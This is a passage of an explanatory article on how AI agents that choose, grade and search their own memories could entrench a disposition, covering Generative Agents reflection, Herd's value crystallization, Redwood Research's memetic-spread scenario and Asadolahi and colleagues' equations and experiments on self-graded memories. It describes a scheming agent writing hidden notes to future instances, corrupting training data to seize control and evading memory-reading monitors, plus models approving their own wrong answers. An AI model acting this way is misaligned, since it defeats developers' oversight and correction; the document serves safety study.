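| D: forty invoices went missing, and the backup restored them | (2, 1, 2) | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

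If the search returns two entries, the question about what worked brings back A and C, the question about what went wrong brings back B and D, and the neutral question brings back C and D. The questions differ only in wording, as the two queries about Maria did. A and C give the model a reason to move the payroll records in one night as well, while B and D give it a reason to set aside time for checks.

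An agent with a disposition towards one-night moves would meet the first of the three conditions if that disposition made it more likely to ask only what had worked. A later section covers experiments that test whether models write such queries. The effect in the example is easy to weaken, since the agent would read all four entries if it asked both of the first two questions or had room for four results. Real embeddings may also separate success from failure less sharply than those in the example, because sentences about the same project have much in common whatever the outcome.

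With keyword search, the exact words matter even more. A search for "failed" finds none of the four entries, although two of them describe problems. A search for "night" finds A, B and C but misses the entry about the lost invoices. An embedding search can find some entries that are worded differently from the query. In Letta's example, a search for "artificial memories" finds an entry about "implanted memories".

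Du suggests sending several versions of a query and merging the results, or adding the agent's current subgoal to the search. Several versions help only if they differ in what they assume. "What went well?" and "What were the benefits?" would both return mostly favorable memories. The subgoal can also contain an assumption, for instance if the agent has already decided to plan a one-night move.

### Reflection as a small loop

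Reflection in *Generative Agents* combines importance ratings and self-written queries in a complete cycle. Park and colleagues introduced it because a character with only raw observations drew poor conclusions. When a user asked Klaus Mueller, a student character, whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he met most often, though only in passing. With reflection, he picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

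The cycle runs as follows:

1. The program adds up the importance ratings of recent events, and reflection starts when the sum exceeds 150. In practice this happened two or three times a day.
2. The model reads the 100 most recent entries in the character's store and writes the three most salient high-level questions that they can answer. One example is "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?"
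3. The program uses each question as a query and retrieves relevant entries, which can include earlier reflections.
4. The model draws five insights from the retrieved entries and cites the ones that support each insight. For Klaus, it concluded that he was dedicated to his research on gentrification, and cited four statements.
5. The program stores the insights as new entries, with pointers to the evidence. Later searches can retrieve them, including searches during the next reflection.

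Uniformly high ratings make reflection start sooner even when they leave the ranking unchanged, because reflection starts once the ratings total more than 150. This takes 76 events if each is rated 2, but only 19 if each is rated 8. A model that rates everything highly would therefore make its characters draw conclusions about themselves more often.

The agent writes its questions from the latest 100 entries, though it can search older ones too. After Klaus spends a day in the library, his questions will probably be about his research and will bring back older entries about research. The wording of a question can also introduce an assumption. Asking what Klaus is passionate about assumes that he is passionate about something, and the search favours entries related to passion. Asking whether he is losing interest in his research could retrieve different evidence from the same store.

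Citations let a person check the evidence for a conclusion, and Du recommends them as a partial defence against false conclusions. However, Du notes that the cited evidence may be unrepresentative. If a one-sided question retrieved evidence for only one side, the conclusion could be wrong even if every citation were accurate. The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. In Klaus's case, one of the four cited statements, that he enjoyed reading a book on gentrification, was itself an earlier reflection, so the same observations could support a conclusion both directly and through that reflection.

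Stored reflections also affect plans, since the program can retrieve them when a character decides what to do. A reflection that Klaus is dedicated to his research could lead him to spend the next day at his desk, which would add more entries about research to the 100 that the model reads next. A disposition could therefore strengthen itself. Park and colleagues did not compare this design with one in which an independent selector wrote the questions, so their results do not show whether any character's disposition grew stronger this way.

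### Why a bad tier decision fails silently

Du calls it "memory blindness" when an agent archives too much and then has no sign that an important fact exists. Suppose the agent has archived the missing-invoices message in full, including the date format. The payroll request does not mention dates or invoices, so the agent writes a reasonable-looking plan without searching, and no error appears. If it had searched and found nothing, the empty result would have entered its context, and it could have tried other words. But an agent cannot deliberately search for a fact when nothing in its context points to it.

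Tests of memory often remove this difficulty. Packer and colleagues asked their agent, MemGPT, questions about earlier conversations. With GPT-4, it answered 92.5% correctly, against 32.1% for GPT-4 with only a summary of those conversations. Each question referred explicitly to something from the past, which gave the agent a reason to search and words to use in the query. The result is good evidence that the agent could find a fact when prompted, but it does not measure how often the agent would search without a prompt. Part of the gap may also arise because the researchers told the MemGPT agent to give its best guess, but told the comparison model to reply "NO ANSWER" if it lacked information.

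In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested whether agents could recall a user's preferences when asked and act on them unprompted. They gave 16 memory systems conversations containing 1,000 user preferences and tested each preference in two ways. One test asked about it directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other gave the agent a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. Agents often passed the direct test but failed the task. Even the best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it had recalled.

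Some of those failures occurred even when the model had no need to search. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole conversation history in its context, already had the relevant text and did not use it. Recall also depends on how the user mentions a fact. Letta, running on GPT-4o-mini, recalled 89.5% of preferences that the user had stated outright, but only 14.3% of those that appeared in passing, for instance in an email that the user wanted polished. GPT-4o-mini with the full history in its context did slightly worse, at 83.7% and 9.1%. Much of the difficulty with passing remarks is therefore recognising that they matter, which a weak model may fail to do whichever memory tier holds them. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a stronger and newer model, recalled 49.0% of them.

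A bad tier decision produces no error message, so Du argues that finding one takes detailed logs of memory operations. Letta's git history shows when the agent moved a note out of the files that are always in view, but not which files the agent read, and no log can contain a search that the agent never made. A more direct test is to repeat the payroll request with the archived note in the context. If the plan now includes a check of the date format, the absence of the note affected the original plan.

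This check would not reveal why the agent archived the note. An agent that favours one-night moves might keep the note about short disruption in view and archive the one about lost invoices, but an agent with no such preference might do the same to save space. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would need to give the agent many pairs of notes, equal in length and relevance, and see whether it consistently archived those that counted against one-night moves.

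### Judgement at writing and at reading

In *Generative Agents*, the model scores an entry's importance when the program creates the entry. A self-written query is produced at search time, so it depends on the current model and whatever is in its context. If a developer replaces the model, the old scores stay in the store, but the new model writes all later queries.

A biased score can distort one entry's rank in every search that includes it, while a biased query can change the order of everything in the store, but only for one search. An agent could therefore collect a fair set of notes over several months, acquire a disposition later, and from then on write queries that retrieve mostly the notes that support it. An audit of the stored ratings would not detect this, because the bias would be in the queries.

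Text that stays in the context can make such a bias in the queries last. Letta's *Best Practices* recommends that developers put such text to good use by creating an always-visible block that tells the agent what to archive and how to word its searches, for example as natural-language questions. A note the agent writes for itself can influence its queries in the same way. If the agent pins the sentence "One-night moves suit this client", that sentence will be in the context whenever the model writes a query. The model might then search for how the billing move kept disruption short, retrieve entry A, and treat the entry as confirmation.

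The agent can also make the claim in a pinned note stronger. Packer and colleagues designed the working context so that the model could revise it as its understanding of its objectives changed, and Letta's *Base tools* include a function that completely rewrites a memory block. After retrieving entry A, the agent could change "suit this client" to "are the best method", and the stronger claim would be in its context when it wrote the next query. A developer's fixed instructions can bias queries just as much, but the agent cannot revise them based on what it retrieves.

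An experimenter studying self-written queries therefore has to record the context along with each query. Two copies of an agent could have the same model, archive and ratings, and differ only in whether the sentence about one-night moves is pinned. If their queries about the billing move differ by more than random variation, the sentence has changed how the agent searches. The sentence might also change the agent's plans directly, whatever the agent retrieves. To test whether the searches themselves affect the plans, the experimenter could keep the sentence pinned and replace the agent's queries with neutral ones.

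## Theory: when self-selected memories could entrench a disposition

A stored conclusion about what an agent's goals mean could affect far more of its behaviour than a pinned sentence about one-night moves, which would affect how it plans data transfers. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) argues that an agent with a lasting memory can change its own *alignment* (the fit between its behaviour and what its developers intended) even if nobody retrains the model or edits its instructions.

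### Conclusions that change how a goal applies

Herd's main example is an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. The agent comes to the conclusion that "people" includes some animals or some AI systems, and it stores that conclusion in memory. The wording of its goal stays the same, but in later sessions the agent applies the goal to those animals or AI systems too. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child may have cared about animals all along, and the new fact changes what that care requires.

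Herd accepts that most of what an agent learns has no such effect. A note about which folder holds the reports, for example, only helps the agent do what it was already trying to do. But developers want agents to remember solutions to new problems, and Herd sees no neat way to separate this learning from the kind that shifts a goal.

Herd also considers an agent that keeps reflecting on its stored conclusions. It might notice conflicts among its values, resolve them and store the results, until its values stop changing. Herd calls this "value crystallization". It could help alignment if the values settle close to what the developers wanted, or harm it if they don't. Herd thinks the end point might depend heavily on the order in which the agent reached its conclusions, or might be predictable from the model's starting tendencies.

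Herd's evidence in 2025 was anecdotal. Some users reported that ChatGPT, under the name "Nova", had claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and people speculated that the product's memory feature contributed. Other reports described long conversations between models that ended in radical statements. Herd calls these signals noisy and says he had not studied them closely or tried to reproduce them. He suggests testing the idea by giving agents a memory and watching their beliefs develop in simple text-based worlds.

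Herd's argument mainly supports the claim that retrieved text can push an agent's behaviour in a new direction, which could happen even if the agent did not select its own memories. A fixed similarity search could retrieve the agent's conclusion that AI systems count as people whenever a task mentioned shutting one down, and might never retrieve it during a task about invoices. Self-selection would add to the effect if the conclusion also changed which entries the agent rated as important or what it searched its memory for. The agent might then collect more and more notes about how AI systems are treated.

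### Notes written for future instances

In May 2025, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. It describes how a disposition could spread even if it were rare at first. It focuses on *scheming*, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers would reject. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread by being copied from one mind to another, or in this case from one running instance of a model to another.

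In Redwood's example, an AI system working inside the company that built it occasionally objects to how the company treats AI systems. Usually it responds in a trivial way, such as replacing filler text in its input with more pleasant words. But once in a while it writes a prominent note in a memory store that humans cannot read, so that future instances will care more about the issue. Those instances add their own notes. Eventually the concern could become strong and lasting enough for the system to try to take control from the company, for instance by secretly corrupting the data that will train later models.

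According to this argument, an instance that wants to influence the distant future gains from persuading later instances to share that aim, because they can carry on the work, while an instance that wants only to finish its current task has no such reason to persuade them. Values concerned with the distant future should therefore reach the memory store more often than their rarity would suggest, and Redwood considers many of them dangerous.

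An example with invented figures shows when this advantage would matter. Suppose 1% of sessions adopt the disposition without any help from memory, and each session that has it leaves one note, which 50 later sessions retrieve. If 1% of those readers adopt the disposition, each note produces half a new case on average, and the disposition levels off at 2% of sessions (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on). If 4% of readers adopt it, each note produces two new cases on average, and the disposition spreads until few sessions lack it. Even a disposition that starts out rare can spread this way if each note produces more than one new case on average.

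An agent that intends to spread a value can raise that number by writing more notes, using words that later queries are likely to contain, or putting the note in a tier that is always visible. A value might also spread unintentionally, when an agent records what it did in the ordinary way and a later instance copies the pattern. Redwood expects developers to catch much of the unintended kind, because an agent that misuses its memory by accident will probably cause problems that people notice. An agent that spreads a value on purpose may try to avoid the checks. Both kinds could meet the three conditions for reinforcement, which concern behaviour and don't require intention.

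Tests before release might miss either kind, because the disposition is rare at that stage and the memory store that would make it common does not exist yet. Redwood points out that testers could build an artificial store as large as the real one and still fail to reproduce the problem, because they couldn't simulate the long sequence of sessions that determined which notes survived.

### Would harmful values win?

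A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubted that such a process would favor power-seeking values. Reinforcement learning already selects strongly among a model's tendencies during training. Selection among written notes is weaker, and the fixed weights of the model reading them limit what a note can make it do. The commenter argued that if training did not produce power-seeking, notes probably won't either. In the near term, the commenter expected notes to spread the faults that training already produces, such as careless work that looks good or tricks that earn a high score.

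The commenter also thought that patient strategies would lose to quick ones. If notes survive by helping with six-month projects, selection happens only twice a year, while a note that brings immediate success can spread many times in that period.

The post's author replied that an ambitious goal need not prevail from the start. It could come from an ambitious task or from the agent reflecting on its aims, and then persist because the agent tried to preserve it. The author added that work done after release lasts, so an agent would more naturally think about later instances there than in a training exercise that disappears when it ends. The commenter accepted this last point but still expected text-based notes to be a poor medium for scheming. Neither offered measurements.

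*Mind Viruses* (2026) later tested whether an idea planted in an agent's initial instructions would spread to other agents through messages. Agents sometimes also wrote the idea into their memory files. Benign goals spread in all the models tested, while misaligned goals spread in only some, and generally less easily. Because the ideas were planted, the results cannot show how often a model would develop one by itself. But they are evidence against the view that harmful goals have a general advantage, at least in those models.

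Redwood Research itself described the risk as speculative in 2025. It knew of no clear examples and could not tell whether misaligned values would spread through a store of text, a store of numerical representations or repeated retraining. Its 2026 follow-up, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls spread after release the most plausible near-term route to consistent misalignment, but still quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were poor at stealth and long-term planning. The follow-up gives an example, a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood attributes the spread to text on the internet, so the case does not involve an agent choosing from its own memory store.

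Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic thinks harmful behaviour could appear in particular contexts without showing up in training, but it sees no reason to expect such behaviour to be strategic or consistent across contexts. It considers the main danger to be a rare harmful action that happens to coincide with a good opportunity. A memory store could carry behaviour from one context to others, so this reassurance depends partly on how much the instances share.

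### Redwood's countermeasures

Several of Redwood's proposals rely on the agent starting out mostly well behaved. Developers can restore it to that state at any time and ask it for help. It could write artificial memory stores that contain harmful notes, which developers would use to test how readily such notes spread. It could also inspect the real store from time to time, but it may come to agree with a note as it reads it, and then not report it. Redwood therefore also suggests statistical checks that don't need the agent's opinion, such as counting how often it refers to each memory, and tests of which memories change its behaviour.

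Another proposal is to monitor the agent with a copy of the same model that cannot access the store. The copy cannot pick up a disposition from notes it never reads, but it may miss bad actions that only make sense with the missing context, and it costs more to run. Comparing the two would help separate dispositions that come from memory from those already in the weights. However, the copy would not always be an independent selector, because a preference in the weights would affect both.

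Developers could also repeat their safety tests throughout the system's life, or limit how much any one memory store can influence. They might divide memory into separate stores, run some instances without memory, or delete the contents periodically. Redwood adds that memories should remain in readable text if possible, although this might make the agent less capable, and text can still carry hidden meanings. It thinks help from the AI system, repeated tests and a monitor without memory could remove much of the risk while reducing performance only slightly.

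None of these arguments shows how fast a disposition would grow. Asadolahi and colleagues provide equations for a narrower problem, in which an agent stores wrong answers and grades some of them as right. These misgraded answers are close to what the Alignment Forum commenter expected to spread first.

### How an inflated score gives a wrong memory more influence

The first theorem compares two memory stores with the same contents. In the honest store, every correct memory has a score of 1 and every wrong one has a score of 0. In the inflated store, correct memories still score 1, but the agent has given each wrong memory a score $b$ between 0 and 1. A memory's influence is the probability that the agent retrieves it, multiplied by how much the agent then trusts it.

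For the retrieval part, Asadolahi and colleagues assume that the probability of retrieving memory $i$ depends on its score $Q_i$ through a *softmax* rule:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{Q_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. At a very low temperature the agent retrieves almost only the top-scoring memories, and at a very high one the scores hardly affect which memories it retrieves.

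Take a store with 10 wrong and 90 correct memories, a temperature of 0.5 and an inflation of 0.8. A correct memory has a weight of $e^{1/0.5} = e^2$, or 7.39. A wrong memory has a weight of $e^0 = 1$ in the honest store and $e^{0.8/0.5} = e^{1.6}$, or 4.95, in the inflated one. The wrong memories' share of retrieval is then

$$\text{honest: } \frac{10 \times 1}{10 \times 1 + 90 \times 7.39} = 1.5\% \qquad \text{inflated: } \frac{10 \times 4.95}{10 \times 4.95 + 90 \times 7.39} = 6.9\%$$

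Inflation has made wrong memories 4.7 times as likely to return. With $W$ wrong and $R$ correct memories, the general formula for this factor is

$$A_{\text{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R\,e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}},$$

and it can never exceed $e^{b/T}$, which is 4.95 here. It comes close to that limit when wrong memories are scarce.

The factor grows quickly as the temperature falls, which might suggest that a more selective search is more dangerous. The shares give a different impression:

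| Temperature | Share of wrong memories, honest scores | Share of wrong memories, inflated scores | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 8.3% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 6.9% | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 1.5% | about 2,900 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the factor is very large because honest scores would have excluded almost all wrong memories. The agent still retrieves fewer of them than at the higher temperatures, because their score of 0.8 is below 1. By contrast, in a store with 90 wrong and 10 correct memories at a temperature of 0.5, the factor is only 1.6, but the share of retrieved memories that are wrong rises from 55% to 86%.

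In the original example, self-grading is worse than accurate grading but better than no grading. A selector that ignored the scores and picked at random would return wrong memories 10% of the time, compared with 6.9% under inflated scores. Under the theorem's assumptions, inflation can at most cancel the benefit of the scores, because no wrong memory ever scores higher than a correct one.

The trust part applies even when the ranking ignores the scores. Suppose the agent retrieves by similarity alone but sees the score next to each entry, and gives an entry with a score of 0 a trust of 0.2, an entry with 0.8 a trust of 0.8, and an entry with 1 full trust (invented values). Inflation then multiplies the influence of each wrong memory by

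$$A_{\text{tr}} = \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(0)} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4,$$

where $\tau$ is the trust that goes with a score. If every memory is equally likely to return, the 10 wrong ones have 2.2% of the total influence in the honest store and 8.2% in the inflated one. In this case the agent's judgement has not selected anything. It has changed only how the agent uses what a neutral search returned, so an experimenter who compared lists of retrieved entries would find no difference. If both effects are present, Asadolahi and colleagues multiply the two factors.

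### What happens over repeated rounds

The first theorem describes a single moment. A loop needs a rule for how today's retrieval affects tomorrow's store, and the second theorem supplies one. Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks is

$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p,$$

with a maximum of 1. Here $e_0$ is the error rate when no trusted memory is wrong, and $\kappa$ (kappa) measures how strongly wrong memories lead to new errors. The agent then grades its new answers. It accepts a wrong answer into the trusted store with probability $\ell$, its leniency, and a correct answer with probability $s$.

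For illustration, let $e_0 = 0.3$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.4$ and $s = 0.9$. Asadolahi and colleagues estimated this value of $\kappa$ for an agent that writes database queries. With a clean store, 30 of the first 100 answers are wrong, and the agent accepts 12 of them. It also accepts 63 of the 70 correct answers, so 12 of its 75 trusted memories, or 16%, are wrong.

The wrong share of the store would stay at 16% if memories had no effect on later answers. With feedback, the error rate in the next round rises to 0.3 + 0.38 × 0.16, or 36.1%. The agent then accepts about 14.4 wrong answers and 57.5 correct ones, so the wrong share rises to 20.1%. It reaches 21.1% and 21.4% in the following two rounds.

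The general rule for the wrong share among newly accepted memories is

$$q(p) = \frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell + \big(1-e(p)\big)\,s}.$$

The store stops changing when the new memories have the same wrong share as the old ones, that is, when $p = q(p)$. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and inserting $e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p$ gives

$$p\,\big[(e_0 + \kappa p)(\ell - s) + s\big] = (e_0 + \kappa p)\,\ell,$$

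and collecting the powers of $p$ gives a quadratic equation:

$$\kappa(\ell - s)\,p^2 + \big(e_0(\ell - s) + s - \kappa\ell\big)\,p - e_0\ell = 0.$$

With the values above, this becomes $-0.19p^2 + 0.598p - 0.12 = 0$. The solutions are 0.215 and 2.93, and a share cannot exceed 1, so the wrong share settles near 21.5%, compared with 16% without feedback. The agent's error rate settles at about 38%.

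The example replaces the whole trusted store in each round. If the store only grew, old entries would slow the change, but the share of wrong memories would still approach the same value. Even if every trusted memory were wrong at first, the share would fall to 48.6%, then 29.5% and 23.7%, and approach 21.5%.

Deleting the bad entries therefore helps only temporarily if the agent stays as lenient and relies on memory as much as before. Three rounds after a complete clean-up, the share of wrong entries is back above 21%. Deletion also does not fully prevent the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues describe, in which a faulty rule returns through records of the actions it shaped. Their own design stores only records of actions and their outcomes. The agent derives new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards, which prevents direct reuse of a faulty rule but does not rule out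 error reproduction.

### When the loop settles and when it runs away

Whether a small disturbance dies out depends on the slope of $q$ at the settling point $p^*$. If the wrong share is slightly too high, the next round multiplies the excess by

$$q'(p^*) = \frac{\kappa\,\ell\,s}{\big(e^*(\ell - s) + s\big)^2},$$

where $e^*$ is the error rate at that point. In the example this is 0.27, so about a quarter of any excess remains after one round. A slope above 1 would make the excess grow.

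The outcome changes as the agent depends more on its memory. The next table keeps the other values fixed and varies only $\kappa$.

| $\kappa$ | Final wrong share from a clean store | Final wrong share from an all-wrong store |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.38 | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 100% |

When $\kappa$ is below 0.70, the loop always settles. At 0.70, $e_0 + \kappa$ reaches 1, so an agent with only wrong memories would get every new task wrong and could never recover by itself. Above about 0.79, the quadratic has no solution, and the share of wrong memories climbs to 100% from any start. The cap on the error rate creates a range between 0.70 and 0.79 in which the outcome depends on the starting share of wrong memories, whereas Asadolahi and colleagues describe a single critical value. With $\kappa$ at 0.75, a store with less than 80% wrong memories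 settles at 40%, and one with more than 80% becomes entirely wrong. In this range, deleting bad entries would have a lasting effect if it brought the wrong share below the dividing line.

The wrong share can grow more slowly for several rounds and still go on to reach 100%. With $\kappa$ at 0.85 and a clean start, it rises by 16 points in the first round and by less than 10 in the second. The gains keep shrinking until round seven, when the share rises by just under 4 points to 50%. They then increase again, and the share reaches 100% in round fourteen. Someone who stopped the experiment after seven rounds could easily conclude, wrongly, that the share was levelling off.

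Real agents will not follow these equations exactly, since the equations treat every trusted memory as equally influential and assume that the error rate rises linearly. Asadolahi and colleagues call their theorems minimal models and say that errors compound as long as $\kappa$ is positive and the error rate rises with the share of wrong memories.

The gap between 16% and 21.5% compares an agent that its memories influence with one that they don't, using the same grader, so it does not measure the effect of self-selection. An independent grader would also produce feedback whenever it let some errors through. If it accepted only 10% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, the wrong share would settle at 4.9%, compared with 4.5% without feedback. If the agent stored and trusted everything, the share would settle at 48%. Measuring the effect of the agent's own judgement requires comparing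 graders while keeping $\kappa$ fixed.

### From wrong answers to values

The algebra works for any two kinds of record, so "wrong" can be replaced by "shows the disposition". For an agent inclined to skip review, $p$ is the share of trusted memories in which it skipped review, and $e_0$ is the rate at which it skips review when no trusted memory shows it doing so. The parameter $\kappa$ is how much such memories make it skip review more often. The chance that it accepts a record is $\ell$ if it skipped review in that record and $s$ if it did not.

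The earlier results were fairly mild because they assumed that $\ell$ is smaller than $s$. This is usually true of an agent that grades facts, since it accepts correct answers more readily than wrong ones. After this substitution, however, an agent that approves of skipping review may well prefer the records in which it did so, which would make $\ell$ larger than $s$. The table below gives the result for three selectors with $e_0 = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 0.38$.

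| Selector | Accepts records with skipped review | Accepts other records | Share of trusted memories with skipped review | Rate of skipping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the disposition | 0.9 | 0.4 | 76% | 59% |
| Indifferent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 48% | 48% |
| Opposes the disposition | 0.4 | 0.9 | 21.5% | 38% |

The agent skips review in 30% of tasks at first. This rate rises by 29 points if the agent selects its own memories and favours the disposition, compared with 18 points if the selector is indifferent. Self-selection accounts for the difference of about 11 points, and ordinary feedback accounts for the other 18. In this model, the disposition changes the selection if it makes $\ell$ and $s$ differ, and the selected memories influence behaviour if $\kappa$ is above zero. With $\kappa$ at zero, the biased agent would still fill 49% of its trusted store with records of skipped review,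 but it would go on skipping review in 30% of tasks.

Retrieval scores can favour a disposition in the same way. Suppose 10 entries support it and score 1, while the other 90 score 0.8. Under the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.5, the 10 entries make up 14% of retrievals, compared with 10% if entries were chosen at random. At a temperature of 0.1, they make up 45%. Here a more selective search does increase the agent's exposure to these entries, because they have the highest scores in the store.

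The model leaves out some ways in which values differ from factual errors. The second theorem assumes fixed acceptance rates, but in Herd's example the stored conclusion changes who counts as a person, so it may also change which past actions the agent regards as successful. The agent would then accept certain records more readily as they accumulated, making the loop stronger than the fixed rates imply. A model of averages also fits Redwood's example poorly, because one prominent note in an always-visible tier may influence an agent more than a thousand ordinary records. The note's share of the store would not indicate the size of its effect.

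The experimenter also has to decide what counts as showing the disposition. For a database query, they can compare the agent's results with those of a reference query. For a value, they need a standard that the agent's memories cannot alter, such as a written specification or the behaviour of the same model with an empty memory store. Comparing the agent with the empty-store model lets them measure change without first deciding whether the change is bad.

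### What outside feedback would have to do

In Du's equations for the memory cycle, feedback from the environment enters the store separately from the agent's own action. This feedback can interrupt the loop by making a bad record less likely to become trusted. In the illustrative case with $\kappa$ at 0.38, a check that caught half of the wrong answers the agent would have accepted, and no correct ones, would reduce leniency from 0.4 to 0.2 and the settled wrong share from 21.5% to 10.2%. With $\kappa$ at 0.85, the same check would make an otherwise runaway loop settle at a wrong share of 13.7% from a clean start.

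The check has to make different mistakes from the agent. Asadolahi and colleagues show this by moving each stored score a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the score of some verifier. If $b$ is the original inflation, the variance of the inflation $b'$ that remains is

$$\operatorname{Var}(b') = \big(1 - \alpha(1-\beta)\big)^2 \operatorname{Var}(b) + \alpha^2 \operatorname{Var}(\eta).$$

Here $\beta$ is the extent to which the verifier's errors follow the agent's bias, and $\eta$ is the rest of its error. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the variance of $\eta$ is a fifth of the original variance. A verifier whose errors are unrelated to the agent's bias ($\beta = 0$) leaves 30% of the original variance. One that largely shares the bias ($\beta = 0.8$) leaves 86%, and one that exaggerates it ($\beta = 1.2$) increases the variance to 126%.

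Evidence from outside the agent's own reasoning, such as whether a program runs or whether a cited document supports a claim, is more likely to meet this requirement. Such tests can miss many errors and still help, if enough of the memories they flag are actually bad. For example, if demoting a good memory does twice as much harm as demoting a bad one does good, more than two-thirds of the flagged memories must be bad.

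Independent feedback is not enough to correct a disposition, because it can favour the behaviour. An agent that skips review and meets its deadline gets prompt and genuine confirmation. When a customer later finds a mistake, the complaint weakens the disposition only if someone records it and links it to the missing review, and the agent retrieves that record before the next deadline. The agent that avoids an interface does not get even this delayed correction.

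A conclusion such as Herd's about people may not lead to a failed test or a complaint. Outside feedback would then have to come from someone who compares the agent's decisions with what its developers meant by "people". Another instance of the same model could do part of this work if it had not read the stored conclusion, but it would be of little use if the model tended to reach that conclusion whenever it considered the question.

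## Experiments on memories graded by the agent that made them

Asadolahi and colleagues measured how often models approve their own mistakes in collections of factual answers. They also measured how much those mistakes affect later answers in an agent that writes database queries. Letting agents approve their own memories is common. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes a family of systems that store lessons based on the agent's own judgement, without separately checking whether they are true.

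### Grading without an answer key

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered factual questions and graded each of its answers without seeing the correct one. The researchers stored each question, answer and grade as one entry, and used the correct answers only afterwards, to check the grades. They did the same with two OpenAI models and pooled three runs for each model.

| Model | Share of its own wrong answers that it graded as right | 95% confidence interval |
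|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 26–35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 49–58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 36–47% |

Asadolahi and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they did not determine the correct answers in the same way for every collection of entries. The finding that models from two companies approved a large share of their own mistakes is more reliable.

The 31% figure for Haiku does not fit other counts in the paper. In a bank of 300 entries, Haiku graded 144 answers as right, but only 15 of them were, so it approved 129 wrong answers. The bank held at most 285 wrong answers, which means Haiku approved at least 45% of them. The 31% figure may come from a larger set, since its interval is about as narrow as 400 independent wrong answers would give. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

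The 15 also show how hard the questions were. A smaller bank of 50 answers must have contained only four right ones, because a perfect grader's top ten included only four. The self-grades put none of these four in the top ten. Grades may be more informative on tasks that the agent usually gets right.

### Counting reuse

An inflated grade affects the agent only if the agent uses the entry. Asadolahi and colleagues counted how often each entry served as an influential example for a later decision. In these banks, retrieval ranked entries by their stored grade. The researchers report that wrong entries with more inflated grades tended to be retrieved as examples more often, but they give no coefficient, so the strength of this association is unknown.

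A positive sign alone is weak evidence. The researchers define an entry's bias as its grade minus its true value, and a wrong entry has a true value of zero. A wrong entry's bias therefore equals its grade, so any rule that ranks by grade will tend to reuse the wrong entries with higher bias. The model's judgement did change what was retrieved, as the first of the three conditions requires, but only because the researchers had chosen a rule that used it.

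This ranking resembles the use of importance scores in *Generative Agents*, but only a self-grade can be checked against the truth. If a model grades its own answer about a country's capital, the correct answer can be looked up. If it rates a missed deadline 8 instead of 5, there is no correct rating to compare that with. The rates at which models approve wrong answers therefore can't be used to estimate the bias in importance scores.

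### Replacing the grader

The inflated grades have at least two possible explanations. Haiku might be too weak a grader, in which case a more capable model should do better. Or the false belief that produced a wrong answer might also make that answer look right to Haiku and to any other model that shares the belief. Grading the same answers with different models helps to separate these explanations.

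Asadolahi and colleagues had several graders reassess the Haiku bank. They measured how closely each grader's scores followed the truth, and how closely its errors followed the bias in Haiku's original grades. They then used each grader to lower the scores of entries it rated as doubtful, leaving the answers unchanged. The last column below gives the correlation between the stored scores and the truth after this correction, compared with 0.22 before.

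| Grader | Correlation with truth | Correlation of errors with original bias | Bank after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, comparing repeated answers | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
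| Checker using outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The same correction reached 0.97 when it used the true answers, so the checker with outside evidence achieved most of the possible improvement. GPT-5.4 achieved little of it, and GPT-5.4-nano made the bank worse. Combining the three GPT models did not help, because the two strongest tended to make similar errors (correlation 0.69). When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even a combination fitted to the true answers had a correlation of 0.42 with them.

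The checker lowered the scores of 123 entries, but none of the 15 right answers that Haiku had approved. Lowering 123 entries at random lowered about 13 of those 15, and the bank's correlation with the truth fell by 0.16, so the improvement did not come simply from distrusting more memories. The checker also came first in each of three tests in which the researchers chose a grader using two runs and measured the improvement on the third.

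A grader's error would correlate with Haiku's original bias even if the two graders had nothing in common, because both are differences from the same true value. If one answer in ten were right and two graders each tossed a fair coin for every entry, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.26. Asadolahi and colleagues acknowledge that the true value contributes to this measure. Part of GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.31 may come from it rather than from a bias GPT-5.4 shares with Haiku.

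The checker also had information that the other graders lacked. GPT-5.4 may have done poorly because it lacked the facts, whether or not it shared Haiku's false beliefs. The correlated errors within the panel make shared beliefs plausible. A stricter test would have Haiku regrade its own answers with the outside evidence in its context. If it then did as well as the checker, the missing evidence would have mattered more than the choice of grader.

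### The text-to-SQL test

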